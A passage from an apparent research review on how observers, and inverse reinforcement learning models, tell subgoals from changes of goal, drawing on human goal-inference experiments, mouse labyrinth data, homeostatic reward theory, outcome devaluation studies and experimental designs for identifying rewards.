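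The best switching probability rose to 0.65 in this experiment, which means a goal would last little more than two steps. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have biased people toward inferring changes. Since the two experiments used the same underlying paths, the rise is probably due more to the question people were asked than to the aliens' behavior.

### Predicting the next trip

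The third experiment used conditions more favorable to subgoals. Each maze had one visible goal, and participants watched the same alien travel to it from up to four starting points. After each trip, they saw two possible routes from a new starting point, one direct and one through a particular unmarked spot. They rated on a nine-point scale which one the alien was more likely to take.

Baker and colleagues created eight conditions by varying whether the example paths were direct, whether there was a wall, and whether the spot was near or far from the goal. In some, the alien's path bent at the spot because a wall was in the way. In others, it bent there even though the maze had no wall or the alien had started on the side where the wall didn't obstruct it.

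People predicted the detour only when the wall couldn't explain the bend, and they became more confident with each further example. Longer detours persuaded them more than short ones. A single odd turn might be a slip, but several trips from different places through the same spot are unlikely to be a coincidence. M3 captures this by starting with a lower probability for subgoals and updating it with each example.

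M1 failed because it always predicts the direct route. M2 and H treat each detour as a random change of goal, so under these models one detour doesn't make another in the same place more likely. Neither model has a natural way to carry a goal over from one trip to the next, so Baker and colleagues had to extend them to get any predictions. The scores of 0.54 therefore depend partly on that extension.

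The design of this experiment favoured subgoals, much as the design of the second had favoured changing goals. Participants knew they were watching one alien in one environment, and both routes on offer ended at the same place, so they could not predict that the alien would go somewhere else. Together, the two experiments show that people use both explanations, but not which one they would choose if a task left both open.

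An earlier experiment by Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, had a similar design. Sixteen people watched a mouse run to a piece of cheese from four starting points. The first run was identical in the two conditions, and every run in both passed through the same unmarked spot. When the runs were direct, people consistently favored the direct route. When the mouse kept turning at the spot, they favored the direct route at first but gradually came to expect the detour. But they had been told that the mouse had learned to take a more or less direct path, so some of their initial preference for a simple goal came from the instructions.

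### The best explanation of a path can be wrong

In Baker and colleagues' experiments, participants seemed to explain movements by changing goals in the first two and by subgoals in the third. The researchers suggest that people first work out which kind of goal best explains all the movements they have seen, and then which particular goal explains each path. To test this idea, they calculated how probable the aliens' movements were under each model, without using people's ratings. The log probability was higher under M2 than under M3 by 9.7 in the first experiment and 27.7 in the second, but higher under M3 by 57.8 in the third. Even the smallest difference, 9.7, means the movements were about 16,000 times as probable under M2.

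The participants' judgments fitted the model that an ideal learner would have picked in each case. It is plausible that people were responding to the movements, but the instructions also changed between experiments, and the calculation can't separate the two effects.

It also doesn't show what the aliens wanted. They were dots, and the researchers made each path in the first experiment by choosing a destination and then a way past the wall. An alien that went round the top and ended up heading for B was therefore heading for B from the start, by the longer way. M2 explains that path as a change of goal, and it beat M3 by 16,000 to 1 across the experiment, although no path was built from a change of goal. The correlations in the table likewise measure how well a model predicts what observers attribute to agents, so a model could score 1 even if the observers were wrong about every agent.

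### Where subgoals come from

M3's subgoal can be any square in the maze, and nothing connects it with the final goal. In the key-and-door example, M3 would represent the key as a place the agent must pass through on its way to the door. It could predict the detour on the next trip, but not that the detour would stop if someone left the door open. It also can't distinguish a means, such as the key, from a separate errand, such as posting a letter.

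In *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (2015), Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum extended the approach to several subgoals and several possible lists of them. Their 29 participants learned about a warehouse where workers collect items on the way to a destination. Each job had one or more item lists, and a worker followed one list on each trip. Workers could also pick up extra items, but only if this added no steps. For each of 22 jobs, participants saw eight paths and had to say how many lists there were and what was on them.

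The model assigns each path to a list by a Chinese restaurant process, which Michini and How use to group single steps. Under the setting that Nakahashi and colleagues chose, the prior probability that all eight paths come from one list is 96%. The model's answers correlated with people's at 0.973. The correlation was 0.644 for a version that analysed each path separately and 0.495 for one that put every item on a path into the list.

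In one job, every path passed item 5 together with other items, and the workers took detours to reach it. People concluded that the list contained only item 5. In another job, no path was longer than it had to be, but people still worked out that one list contained item 1 and the other item 3, because the workers kept passing the same items. If a worker passes one of three items at random on each trip, the chance that eight trips all pass a given item is 1 in 6,561.

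Nakahashi and colleagues also simulated a helper that watches a worker set off, guesses which item is on the list and fetches it. After seeing only a few earlier trips, a helper using their model did almost as well as one that knew the lists.

This is good evidence that people can identify subgoals from a handful of trips. It doesn't show that they can tell subgoals from changes of mind, because the participants knew that every worker had a list. A scheduler chose the lists, which could differ between trips, so a worker who fetched item 1 in the morning and item 3 in the afternoon had new instructions but perhaps the same goal of doing the job. The model also leaves out why an item is on the list, and Nakahashi and colleagues describe their scenarios as extremely simple compared with real behaviour.

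Some later work connects the steps with the final goal. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and Mansinghka (2024) asked people to guess which word someone was spelling by stacking lettered blocks. Their model proposes words that fit the part already built, then rejects those that would make the builder's actions irrational. It predicted people's guesses better than a model that evaluated hundreds of words exactly, and it explained why misleading early letters led people to guess wrong. If the blocks read "art" and the builder then puts a "p" on top, an observer may drop her first guess and settle on "part". The observer has changed her mind, but the builder may have wanted "part" from the first block.

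Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, go further and model the body and the physics of the scene. Their model works out each step by planning toward a finished arrangement of blocks. For example, a step might be to pick up one block so that the blocks resting on it fall into their final positions. In one experiment, 60 people judged which arrangement someone was building, or which action the builder would take given the arrangement, and the model closely matched their judgments. Unlike M3, this model explains why a builder pursues each subgoal. But the goal is always one fixed final arrangement, so the experiment can't show when people would decide that a builder had changed her mind.

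### How long people expect a goal to last

People seem to assume from infancy that goals persist. Hernik and Southgate (2012), in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, found that nine-month-olds expect an agent to keep pursuing its previous goal when new options appear, even without evidence of how the agent ranks them against the old one. According to the review *Infants’ Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, infants in eye-tracking studies could predict where an action was going only after seeing it completed at least once. So they seem to need some evidence of a goal before they expect it to continue.

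People also expect an agent to change its route when circumstances change. In experiments by Gergely, Csibra and colleagues, infants watched a circle jump over an obstacle to reach an object. When the experimenters moved the obstacle aside, the infants looked longer if the circle still jumped than if it went straight, which suggests that the jump surprised them. Infants who had first seen the circle jump with no obstacle in its way looked equally long at both. The unexplained detour may have made them unsure whether reaching the object was the circle's only goal, much as adults came to suspect a subgoal in the third experiment.

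How readily people look for a further goal depends on whom they are watching. In *Beyond rationality*, people quickly learned an agent's peculiar way of moving and discounted it when interpreting the agent's actions. Whether they explained an extra movement by a goal depended on how efficient the movement was for that agent. A loop round a square might suggest an errand if a brisk walker makes it, but not if the walker habitually wanders. The models of Baker and colleagues use one noise level for all the agents in an experiment, so they don't account for these differences between agents.

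Assuming that goals persist works fairly well for people, partly because they hold on to goals for too long. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with a game in which players collected three kinds of marine animals to fill as many fishing nets as possible. Players stuck with their current goal long after another would have served them better. Their overall aim stayed the same, so they were persisting with a subgoal. An observer who saw a player carry on could conclude that nothing important had changed, when the circumstances had changed and the player had been slow to respond.

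Observers also consider explanations that none of the four models includes. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), people watched robots at three stages of learning a task. Some inferred that a robot was trying to learn about its environment, and others that it had no goal. Baker and colleagues ruled out the possibility that there was no goal in their experiments by telling participants that the aliens were intelligent and moved toward goals.

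A stricter test would show people an agent whose task has several steps and whose goal sometimes changes, and ask them to tell a new step from a new goal. *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) uses such a task, but the observer is a robot and the person it observes is simulated. The two prepare food together, and each recipe specifies which steps must come in order and which can come in any order. In some runs the person keeps one goal, and in others she switches partway through. The recipes let the robot check whether a new action is a possible next step in the dish it infers she is making, which M3 cannot do. A human observer who knew the recipes could make the same check.

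## Do mice in a labyrinth have three rewards or one?

An observer can use a recipe to work out which actions can belong to the same dish, but an animal has no recipe, so the observer has to decide which needs and memories to include in the state. Dynamic IRL, hierarchical inverse Q-learning, SWIRL and PRISM were all tested on the same recordings of mice in a labyrinth, and whether those mice seem to have three rewards or one depends largely on this decision.

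### A night in the maze

In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) put one mouse at a time in a cage, opened a tunnel from the cage to a dark labyrinth, and left the animal alone for seven hours. The labyrinth had 63 junctions and 64 dead ends, or 127 nodes in total. One dead end had a water port. When a mouse poked it, the port released a drop of about 0.03 millilitres, then nothing for 90 seconds.

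Ten of the mice had gone without water for up to a day. They had food in the cage but could get water only from the port. Another ten had both food and water in the cage, and the port was switched off for them. Rosenberg and colleagues excluded one of these because it barely entered the maze.

All ten thirsty mice found the port within 2,000 seconds. After about ten drinks, they usually ran to it from the entrance without a wrong turn. Yet they spent 84% of their time in the maze exploring, which Rosenberg and colleagues define as any time not on a direct path to the port or the exit. After about 90% of their drinks, they went on to explore. The mice with free water explored for 95% of their time in the maze.

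The two groups also explored in nearly the same way, although thirst somewhat reduced the time spent exploring. At junctions, the mice preferred going forward to turning back and tended to alternate left and right turns. The strength of these habits varied by only about 3% between animals, thirsty or not.

The second group wasn't thirsty and its port never gave water, so the comparison doesn't show what thirst alone does. Separating the two effects would take thirsty mice with a port that gives no water and sated mice with a port that does.

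### What the models recovered

To apply dynamic IRL, Ashwood and colleagues selected about 200 similar trips from each group and divided them into one-second steps. For the thirsty mice, they found a water map, which rewards the port, and a home map, which rewards home. The water map had the larger weight at the start of a trip, but after about six seconds home was more rewarding than the port. For the other mice, they found a home map and an "explore" map, which rewards many places in the maze, especially one near the entrance.

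Ashwood and colleagues attribute the fall in the water weight to satiation and fatigue. But six seconds is very short for either, and the mice kept coming back to the port for hours, so a single drop can't have quenched much of their thirst. A practised mouse could run from the entrance to the port in as little as two seconds, so by six seconds it had probably just drunk and the port was empty.

Ke and colleagues used much longer recordings, 238 trajectories of 500 steps, each step being a move from one node to the next. They tried SWIRL with two to five modes and judged that three fit best, which they call water, home and explore. In their preferred version, the reward depends on the mouse's current and previous locations. In the water mode, reaching the port always earns a high reward. In the explore mode, the reward on a scale from 0 to 1 is 0.7 for arriving at the port, 0.4 for staying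 there and 1.0 for leaving. Ke and colleagues connect the high reward for leaving with the 90-second delay.

PRISM found the same three modes in the same 238 trajectories. Sheng and colleagues report a held-out log-likelihood of −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. If these are averages per step, PRISM typically assigned the observed action a probability of 52%, and SWIRL 48%. PRISM's higher score may be partly artificial, because its network receives as input the action it is scored on predicting.

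More modes would have fitted better still:

| Number of modes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM's held-out log-likelihood | −0.87 | −0.76 | −0.65 | −0.59 | −0.55 | −0.52 |

Sheng and colleagues give three reasons for stopping at three modes. The first is that the task has only two explicit events, reaching the water and reaching home, which leaves exploration as the third mode. This reason relies on what the researchers already knew about the maze. The second is that they see a plateau beginning at four modes, but the score keeps rising more slowly, with the third mode adding 0.11, the fourth 0.06 and the sixth still 0.02. The third is that three modes allow a direct comparison with SWIRL, which is a matter of convenience. The segments also depend on the chosen settings. Sheng and colleagues penalised frequent switching only in this experiment, and did so because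 the penalties produced longer segments that matched visits to the port and home.

Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, study mice in a maze with a different kind of model, which learns a set of motifs (patterns of movement that recur across behaviours) and represents each strategy as a weighted combination of them. They report that the motifs explain how behaviour varies between tasks and over time. But for the maze they assume that the mouse switches among strategies with different rewards, so their results can't be evidence that it does.

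Their equations also show how easily the two explanations can be confused. Each motif's weight in a strategy combines the immediate reward with the value of what comes later. So the weights could change after a drink because the port is now empty, even if the reward stays the same. To recover the reward, Wang and colleagues subtract the later value, but they calculate that value as if the current strategy would continue.

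### Why one reward fits so badly

A single reward did worst in every comparison, but it was at a serious disadvantage because the state in these models didn't include the mouse's thirst, its last drink or its last turn. In PRISM with one mode, and in the fixed-reward methods that Ashwood and colleagues and Ke and colleagues used for comparison, the reward depends only on the mouse's present location, or on its location and action.

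The shape of the maze makes that memory essential. The maze has no loops, so a mouse has to leave a dead end the way it came, crossing the same junctions in the opposite direction. A policy that depends only on location gives the same mix of turns at a junction whether the mouse is on its way in or out. A model with two modes can use one for each direction, whatever the mouse wants.

The "home" mode may partly reflect exploration. Its reward is highest at the first junction, which the mouse crosses whenever it enters or leaves the maze or moves from one half to the other. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that mice sometimes passed this junction on the way to other places. Some of the home segments end one junction short of it. A mouse that walks back toward the entrance and then into an unexplored branch may have been exploring the whole time.

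SWIRL's two-location memory would be enough to distinguish the way in from the way out. In the main comparison, though, Ke and colleagues use this memory only with several modes, and their single-reward model has no memory. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from switching rewards and how much from remembering the previous node.

Rosenberg and colleagues mention a follow-up experiment in which three water ports became active in a fixed cycle, and the mice quickly learned to visit them in the right order. A model based only on the mouse's current location would need a separate mode for each port, even though the mice went to all three for water.

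### Reward as relief from a need

The rival account gives the mouse one objective and a larger state, which includes its thirst, the time since its last drink and what it knows about the maze. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, offer a precise way to include thirst. They describe the body by a list of quantities $h_i$, such as its temperature or its glucose level, each with a setpoint $h_i^*$ that the body tries to maintain. The drive measures how far the body is from its setpoints:

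$$D(H) = \left(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\right)^{1/m}$$

Here $H$ stands for all the quantities together, and $m$ and $n$ are constants. The reward for an outcome is the reduction in drive that it brings:

$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

For example, let $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, and measure a mouse's water deficit in drops. If water is its only need, the drive is the square of the deficit. A mouse that is ten drops short gets a reward of 100 − 81 = 19 from its next drop. At three drops short, the reward is 5, and with no deficit, it is −1. If the mouse is three drops short of water and also ten units short of food, the next drop gives a reward of only about 0.3. In the labyrinth, the thirsty mice had food at home and water in the maze, so as a mouse became hungry, the cage would gain value relative to the port under the same reward function.

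Keramati and Gutkin prove that maximising this reward is the same as keeping the body close to its setpoints, provided the animal discounts the future. In discrete steps, the proof takes one line, because each drive level appears twice in the sum:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t = D(H_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} D(H_t)$$

The animal's starting condition fixes the first term, so the animal can increase its total reward only by lowering its future drives. Without discounting, only the first and last drive levels would matter, and a path through dangerous dehydration would be as good as a safe one.

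### Is thirst a state or a change of values?

An observer who recorded only locations would see the reward at the port fall from 19 to 5 and then to −1, and would reasonably say that the reward had changed. Ashwood and colleagues use "reward" in this sense when they say that thirst and fatigue can change how much an animal values a reward. Keramati and Gutkin would describe the same mouse as having a constant reward function and a changing bodily state.

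In their formula, a change in the setpoint would be a change in reward. If the body began to defend a lower level of water, for example, the animal would rank the same future bodily conditions differently. Drinking alters $H$, which is part of the mouse's state. A sweet taste can make an animal overestimate how much a food will help, but that is a mistaken belief, not a change in reward. In ordinary thirst the setpoint stays where it is, so thirst is better treated as a state.

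Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that animals eat and drink before any deficit is detectable. This weakens the objection that a sated mouse doesn't want water and doesn't care about its future thirst. Keramati and Gutkin also describe an experiment in which animals received daily injections of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. When the cue came without alcohol on the ninth day, the animals' temperature rose above normal, which shows that the cue had triggered a defence in advance.

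A reflex could explain that response. We would have better evidence that one objective covers both conditions if a sated mouse learned to press a lever for water it would need an hour later. Keramati and Gutkin's theory predicts that animals can learn arbitrary actions of this kind, such as pressing a lever for warmth when a cue signals that cold is coming.

Thirst also has to be measurable independently of the mouse's trips to the port, or it becomes just another mode. Researchers could measure it by how much the mouse has drunk or by the concentration of its blood.

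Exploration is harder to explain as relief from a need. If exploring satisfied a need, mice would be least likely to enter the maze just after leaving it. Rosenberg and colleagues found instead that the rate of entry was highest right after a mouse returned to the cage and fell to about a quarter of that over the next minute. A single objective for these mice would therefore need a separate reward for exploring, perhaps for checking places the mouse hasn't visited recently. That reward could stay constant through the night, competing with a reward for water that grows and shrinks with thirst.

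The state should also include what the mouse knows. A thirsty mouse that hasn't found the port has to search for it, and its search looks like exploration. One mouse suddenly began to collect water five times as often after a total of 1,380 seconds in the maze, and to take long direct routes to the port five times as often after 2,070 seconds. Learning is the obvious explanation, since a mouse can't know the way just from being thirsty. Computational modelling by Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, suggests that mice in a similar labyrinth do much of their learning before they find any reward, by building a model of the maze. Ashwood and colleagues used clustering to choose similar trips, which happened to leave out roughly the first 25 trips by each mouse. This suited them because they weren't studying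 learning. Ke and colleagues instead assume that the mice acted optimally, because the mice were running perfect paths within the first hour.

### Leaving the port

A mouse would leave the port after a drink whether its reward changes or stays fixed, even though leaving seems to be the clearest sign of a change. In a switching model, the mouse's water mode ends after it drinks, and it leaves because it is now in explore mode. With a fixed reward, it leaves because it can't drink again for 90 seconds and can use that time to explore. If it explores for 80 seconds and then runs back, it can drink almost as soon as if it had waited at the port.

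Ke and colleagues write that the delay forces the mice to leave. Rosenberg and colleagues say, more accurately, that the mice weren't obliged to leave, since a mouse could have waited. The departures therefore show that the mice valued something besides water, but not that the value of water had changed.

Many of the mice's fast runs to the port also earned no water because they arrived before the 90 seconds were over. The switching account explains this easily, because SWIRL's water mode rewards arrival whether or not the port gives water. A mouse with one objective wouldn't make such runs if it could time the delay exactly, but if it was unsure of the delay, it might well spend a few seconds checking.

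The fitted models can't be used to settle this because they measure time in moves between nodes. A typical mouse made about 16,000 moves in the night and spent a little under half of the seven hours in the maze, so 90 seconds is roughly 120 moves. SWIRL's memory of two locations is far too short for that. PRISM's network can retain a longer history, but its inputs are locations and actions, which don't show how many seconds have passed or whether the last visit produced water.

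### What would favour either account

Changing the port's refill delay would help show whether a mouse has one objective or switches between several. If the port refilled at once, a mouse with one objective should learn to stay for several drops, until it was no longer thirsty enough to prefer another drop to exploring. If reaching the port ends the water mode, the mouse should still leave after one drop. With a delay of ten minutes, a mouse with one objective should learn to come back later, while a mouse that switches modes should return about as soon as before. The researchers would have to fix the switching probabilities beforehand, since a switching model refitted to the new behaviour could match either result.

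Giving the mice water before the session would change their thirst without changing the maze. The single-objective account predicts that they would make fewer trips to the port, with the reduction depending on their remaining water deficit. Researchers could also give water during the session by delivering it straight to the stomach. In experiments that Keramati and Gutkin describe, thirsty animals wouldn't work to get water delivered this way, but it satisfied their thirst as effectively as drinking did. PRISM, as fitted, would predict no immediate change in behaviour after such a delivery, because the mouse's past locations and actions would be the same.

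A switching model that took measured thirst as an input could also predict fewer trips. Distance to the port might still distinguish the two accounts. With one objective, a slightly thirsty mouse should go to the port from nearby but not from eleven junctions away, while a very thirsty mouse should go from either place. In a switching model with a fixed water reward, thirst would change how often the mouse entered the water mode, but not how much it valued the port once in that mode.

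The route home could reveal whether a mouse takes its later thirst into account. In the original experiment it had little reason to do so, because it could return to the port from the cage within seconds. If a sound sometimes warned the mouse that the tunnel would close for an hour once it went home, a mouse that planned ahead should visit the port first, even if it wasn't yet thirsty. In SWIRL and PRISM, a mouse in the home mode plans as if it will never want water again, so it should go straight home. A detour would count against both models, but it would not prove that the reward was fixed, because a mouse that foresaw a change of reward and planned for it would make the same detour.

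None of the papers that fit these switching or drifting rewards also fits a single reward using a state that includes thirst, time since the last drink and knowledge of the maze. Ashwood and colleagues mention that Reddy used a fixed-reward method on the same task in 2022, but describe it only as a static form of IRL. Much of the single-reward account could be tested on the existing recordings, which include the time of every drink. With ten levels for the time since the last drink and five for estimated thirst, the 127 locations become 6,350 states, fewer than half of the 16,129 that SWIRL's two-location memory requires. Knowledge of the maze would be harder to include, but a first test could leave out the first hour, which would remove most of the learning.

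## Which observations and experiments would separate the two?

Changing the port's refill delay would help show which account fits the mice, because the two predict different responses. An observer can test any demonstrator the same way, by changing one thing about a later segment and checking whether the earlier segment changes too.

### A choice of letterboxes

Suppose a woman sets out with a letter and ends up at home. Letterbox X is three steps from her starting point and six from home, and letterbox Y is four steps from her starting point and two from home. Each step gives her a reward of $-1$, and she follows a Boltzmann policy with $\beta = 1$.

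If she wants the whole trip to be short, she compares nine steps for X with six for Y and chooses Y with probability 0.953. If for now she wants only to post the letter, she compares three steps for X with four for Y and chooses Y with probability 0.269. Choosing Y is therefore evidence of 3.5 to 1 that she wants a short trip overall, while choosing X is evidence of 15 to 1 that for now she wants only to post the letter.

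If she instead lived two steps from X and six from Y, the whole-trip planner would choose X with probability 0.993 and the other agent would choose it with probability 0.731. Seeing her choose X would therefore favour the whole-trip planner by only 1.4 to 1.

The second layout is still useful when combined with the first. An agent that wants only to post the letter might choose Y because it likes that letterbox, perhaps for its later collection. If it likes Y enough to walk two extra steps, it chooses Y with probability 0.731, which makes the first layout nearly useless by itself. But it will choose Y just as often in the second layout, whereas the whole-trip planner will almost always switch to X. Seeing Y in the first layout and X in the second favours the planner by 4.8 to 1, and three such pairs favour it by about 110 to 1.

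This test shows whether she plans across the boundary. Planning across it doesn't show that she has only one reward, because someone who expects to want different things later can plan for them too, as the two-by-two table implies. Choosing X doesn't show that her reward changed, either. An agent with one fixed reward also chooses X if it is only recursively optimal, like the agent that takes the nearest key.

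Biologists have used similar layouts with vervet monkeys. Teichroeb (2015), in *Vervet monkeys use paths consistent with context‐specific spatial movement heuristics*, notes that the routes captive vervets took in earlier work could be explained by either planning three steps ahead or avoiding risk. She gave wild vervets six equally rewarding food sites, and single animals took the shortest route in fewer than half the trials.

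*Vervet monkey (Chlorocebus pygerythrus) behavior in a multi-destination route* describes a layout in which always going to the nearest remaining site never gives the shortest route. The monkeys took the shortest route 26% of the time in that layout and 91% of the time when the sites formed a pentagon. The higher figure is weaker evidence of planning, because going to the nearest remaining site around a regular pentagon also gives the shortest route.

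### Removing the later goal

Suppose the agent in the key-and-door example learns that opening the door no longer brings a reward. If it wanted the key only to open the door, it should stop fetching the key. If its current reward is for the key itself, it should keep fetching it.

The test is less useful for composite tasks, because under either explanation the woman would still post her letter if she no longer needed to go home.

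Psychologists call their version of this test outcome devaluation. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food that didn't depend on pressing. They then conditioned an aversion to the lever food in one group and to the other food in a control group. When the rats returned to the lever, the first group pressed less than the control group.

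The lever gave no food during this test, so the rats couldn't learn to press less by tasting the food again. The control group matters because an aversion might make a rat less active in general. Adams and Dickinson confirmed afterwards that the two aversions were about equally strong. Their result is good evidence that the rats pressed the lever to get the food. It doesn't show that the rats' rewards were stable, since the experimenters deliberately changed how much the rats valued the food.

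The removal test can fail after long practice. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, Adams discovered that devaluation affects responses after moderate training but not after overtraining, and many later experiments replicated this. An overtrained rat may keep pressing for food it no longer wants. From the test alone, we would conclude that the rat valued pressing for its own sake, when it may only have a habit.

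The amount of practice doesn't reliably predict when this happens. López, Soto and Bura (2016) cite a study with contrary findings on overtraining. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats showed a significant devaluation effect after 16 training sessions but not after two or eight. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats trained to press for alcohol were still sensitive to devaluation after at least 100 sessions, although individuals varied.

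Habits of this kind have been hard to produce in people in the laboratory. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five experiments in which longer training failed to make behaviour more habitual. Two of them used a task that Tricomi and colleagues had earlier used to show the effect. In that task, participants press keys to earn two snacks, then eat one of them until they are tired of it.

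Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suggest that many people who kept pressing in such studies still wanted the food. They knew they wouldn't have to eat it at once, and might have been saving it for later. So the researchers replaced the snacks with money and turned one outcome into a loss. They analysed results from 107 students: 55 who trained for one day and 52 who trained for three.

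Longer training made no difference, and most participants reduced their responses to the outcome that now cost them money. Apparently habitual responses were more common among people who had misunderstood the devaluation instructions. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also reanalysed two earlier snack studies and found that people were more likely to seem habitual if the devaluation had worked less well on them. These additional analyses were exploratory, but they point to a serious problem with any removal test. The observer must check that each demonstrator has lost the later goal, because a group average can hide those who still have it.

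Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe experiments in which people acted out of habit when they had to respond quickly but adjusted to the new values when they had longer to prepare. A demonstrator who keeps fetching the key when rushed, but not when given more time, is probably acting out of habit.

### Supplying the subgoal or offering a way past it

An experimenter could give the agent the key at the start. If the key is only a means to opening the door, the agent should go straight to the door. If the agent's current reward is for visiting the place where the key was, it should still go there.

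The result is harder to interpret if the agent simply wants to have a key. The gift then satisfies its current desire, so we have to look at what it does next. An agent that wanted to open the door all along can head there at once, while one that will only come to want this later has no reason to go yet. But if satisfying the first desire immediately produces the second, both agents will go straight to the door. The test is therefore better at detecting changes in desire that don't depend on completing a step than changes that do.

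Someone could test this with the robot arm by putting the pot in the gripper before the operator begins. If the operator carries it directly to the stove, that would support the idea that grasping was a step of the task. If the operator puts the pot down and picks it up again, grasping may have a value of its own, or the operator may be repeating a practised sequence.

A shortcut past the subgoal provides a similar test. If someone leaves the door open, an agent that wanted the key only to unlock it will walk straight in, while an agent that wants the key for its own sake will still fetch it. But the woman will still detour to the letterbox if the letter is in her pocket, even when there is a direct path home. Taking the shortcut is therefore good evidence that the subgoal was a means, while refusing it could indicate either a necessary part of the task or a separate desire.

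The main confound is what the demonstrator knows. When the aliens in Baker and colleagues' maze ignored a gap in the wall, observers took this as evidence about their goals, but an agent that hadn't noticed the gap would take the same path. The experimenter should therefore first let the demonstrator use the shortcut in a task where the subgoal doesn't matter.

### Changing the order

Suppose a woman usually posts a letter and then buys bread, starting near the letterbox. We can instead have her start next to the bakery. If one objective covers both errands and she plans the whole trip, she should now buy the bread first whenever that makes the trip shorter. If she wants only to post the letter at first and comes to want bread later, she should still post the letter first and then come back to the bakery.

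A fixed reward can also require a particular order. The agent has to take the key before it can open the locked door, and the woman may post the letter first because the last collection is in ten minutes. The observer needs to know about such constraints before taking an inefficient order as evidence that the reward changed. Habit could also explain an inefficient order, because someone who has made the same round every day may follow the old order once or twice after the bakery becomes more convenient.

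This test works better if the experimenter also varies when the errands become available. If the woman wants bread only from noon onward, she should ignore the bakery before then, wherever she starts. If posting the letter makes her want bread, she should want it earlier on days when she posts the letter earlier. But even a regular change at noon could be due to hunger or opening hours, so the observer must measure these as part of her circumstances.

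### Trading one goal for another

The most direct test applies the definition of a reward change by offering the same choice twice. Suppose we offer the woman a free lift when she reaches square 2 on her way out, either to the left end of the street or home. We repeat the offer there on her way back, when she has a new letter in her pocket that matters as much as the old one. If she has one fixed objective that includes posting letters, she should choose the left end both times. If she was going to the café and has lost interest in it, she should choose the left end the first time and home the second.

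The original state is hard to restore. She may be tired by the time of the second offer, or she may have seen a notice that the café is closed. The experimenter therefore has to match her physical condition and beliefs, as well as her location, across the two offers. A single reversal could also be a mistake, so it's better to repeat the offers and compare how often she chooses each place.

The experimenter can also vary the distances to measure how much the demonstrator values one goal relative to another. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that takes the shortest path to a square $x$ and passes through another square, $y$, on the way. The agent may value only $x$, or it may also value $y$ and choose a shortest path that includes it. Moving the walls can distinguish these explanations, but watching the agent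 in the same maze again wouldn't.

In their example, the new walls show that $y$ is rewarding. Another maze shows that the agent prefers $y$ when it is at most four steps away and $x$ is at least eleven. With a discount factor of 0.9, choosing $y$ at four steps over $x$ at eleven implies that $y$ is worth at least 0.9⁷, or about 48%, as much as $x$. This choice gives information about the rewards themselves that neither segment provides alone.

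Amin and Singh show how efficient these trades could be if an experimenter had complete control over where actions lead. Their method has two stages:

1. The experimenter pairs up the states. In each state, one action lets the agent stay and the other takes it to the paired state. The agent's choices show which state in each pair is better, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same procedure finds the worst.
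2. In every remaining state, the agent chooses between staying there and a gamble that sends it permanently to the best or the worst state. The experimenter adjusts the odds of each gamble, halving the range of possible values each time.

If an agent is indifferent between staying in a state and a gamble with a 30% chance of the best state and a 70% chance of the worst, that state is worth 0.3 on a scale where the worst is 0 and the best is 1. For 100 states, each stage of the search for the best and worst takes about seven experiments, and about seven more determine all the other values to within 0.01. In general, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of the number of states to the permitted error.

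Real experimenters can't send a mouse from any place to any other at will, so Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls on a grid of 100 squares. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. The observer saw the agent's choice in every square, but not the rewards.

With one maze, even the best result had an error of more than 5 in some square's reward. A method that chose each new maze to rule out as many rewards as possible reduced the largest error to 0.27 after 25 mazes. Random mazes reduced it to 0.97 at best, which the selective method matched after 16 mazes. This is strong evidence that well-chosen environments can resolve questions that one environment leaves open.

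All of these experiments assume that the agent's reward stays the same. Suppose the agent prefers $s$ to $s'$ in one maze and $s'$ to $s$ in the next because its reward has changed. If the observer combines the two results, the only rewards consistent with both give the two states equal scores, so the observer will wrongly conclude that the agent is indifferent. To look for a change, the observer should run a separate set of trades in each segment and compare the results.

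Later work has made choosing environments more practical. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses many tasks to learn rewards that also apply to new ones, and *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends IRL methods to demonstrations from different environments. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an observer who can choose only from a fixed set of environments and wants to use as few demonstrations as possible, which is closer to the situation of someone working with an animal or a busy human expert.

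### Checking one reward across environments

Cao and colleagues proved that an observer can identify a shared reward from two suitable environments. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a condition the observer can check. It assumes that each expert follows a Boltzmann policy and that the observer knows the discount factors and where actions lead.

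As the formula in the section on recorded behaviour showed, a policy and a set of state values determine the reward. If two experts share a reward, the two versions of that formula must agree for every state and action:

$$\log \pi^1(a \mid s) + v^1(s) - \gamma_1\,\mathbb{E}_1[v^1(s')] = \log \pi^2(a \mid s) + v^2(s) - \gamma_2\,\mathbb{E}_2[v^2(s')]$$

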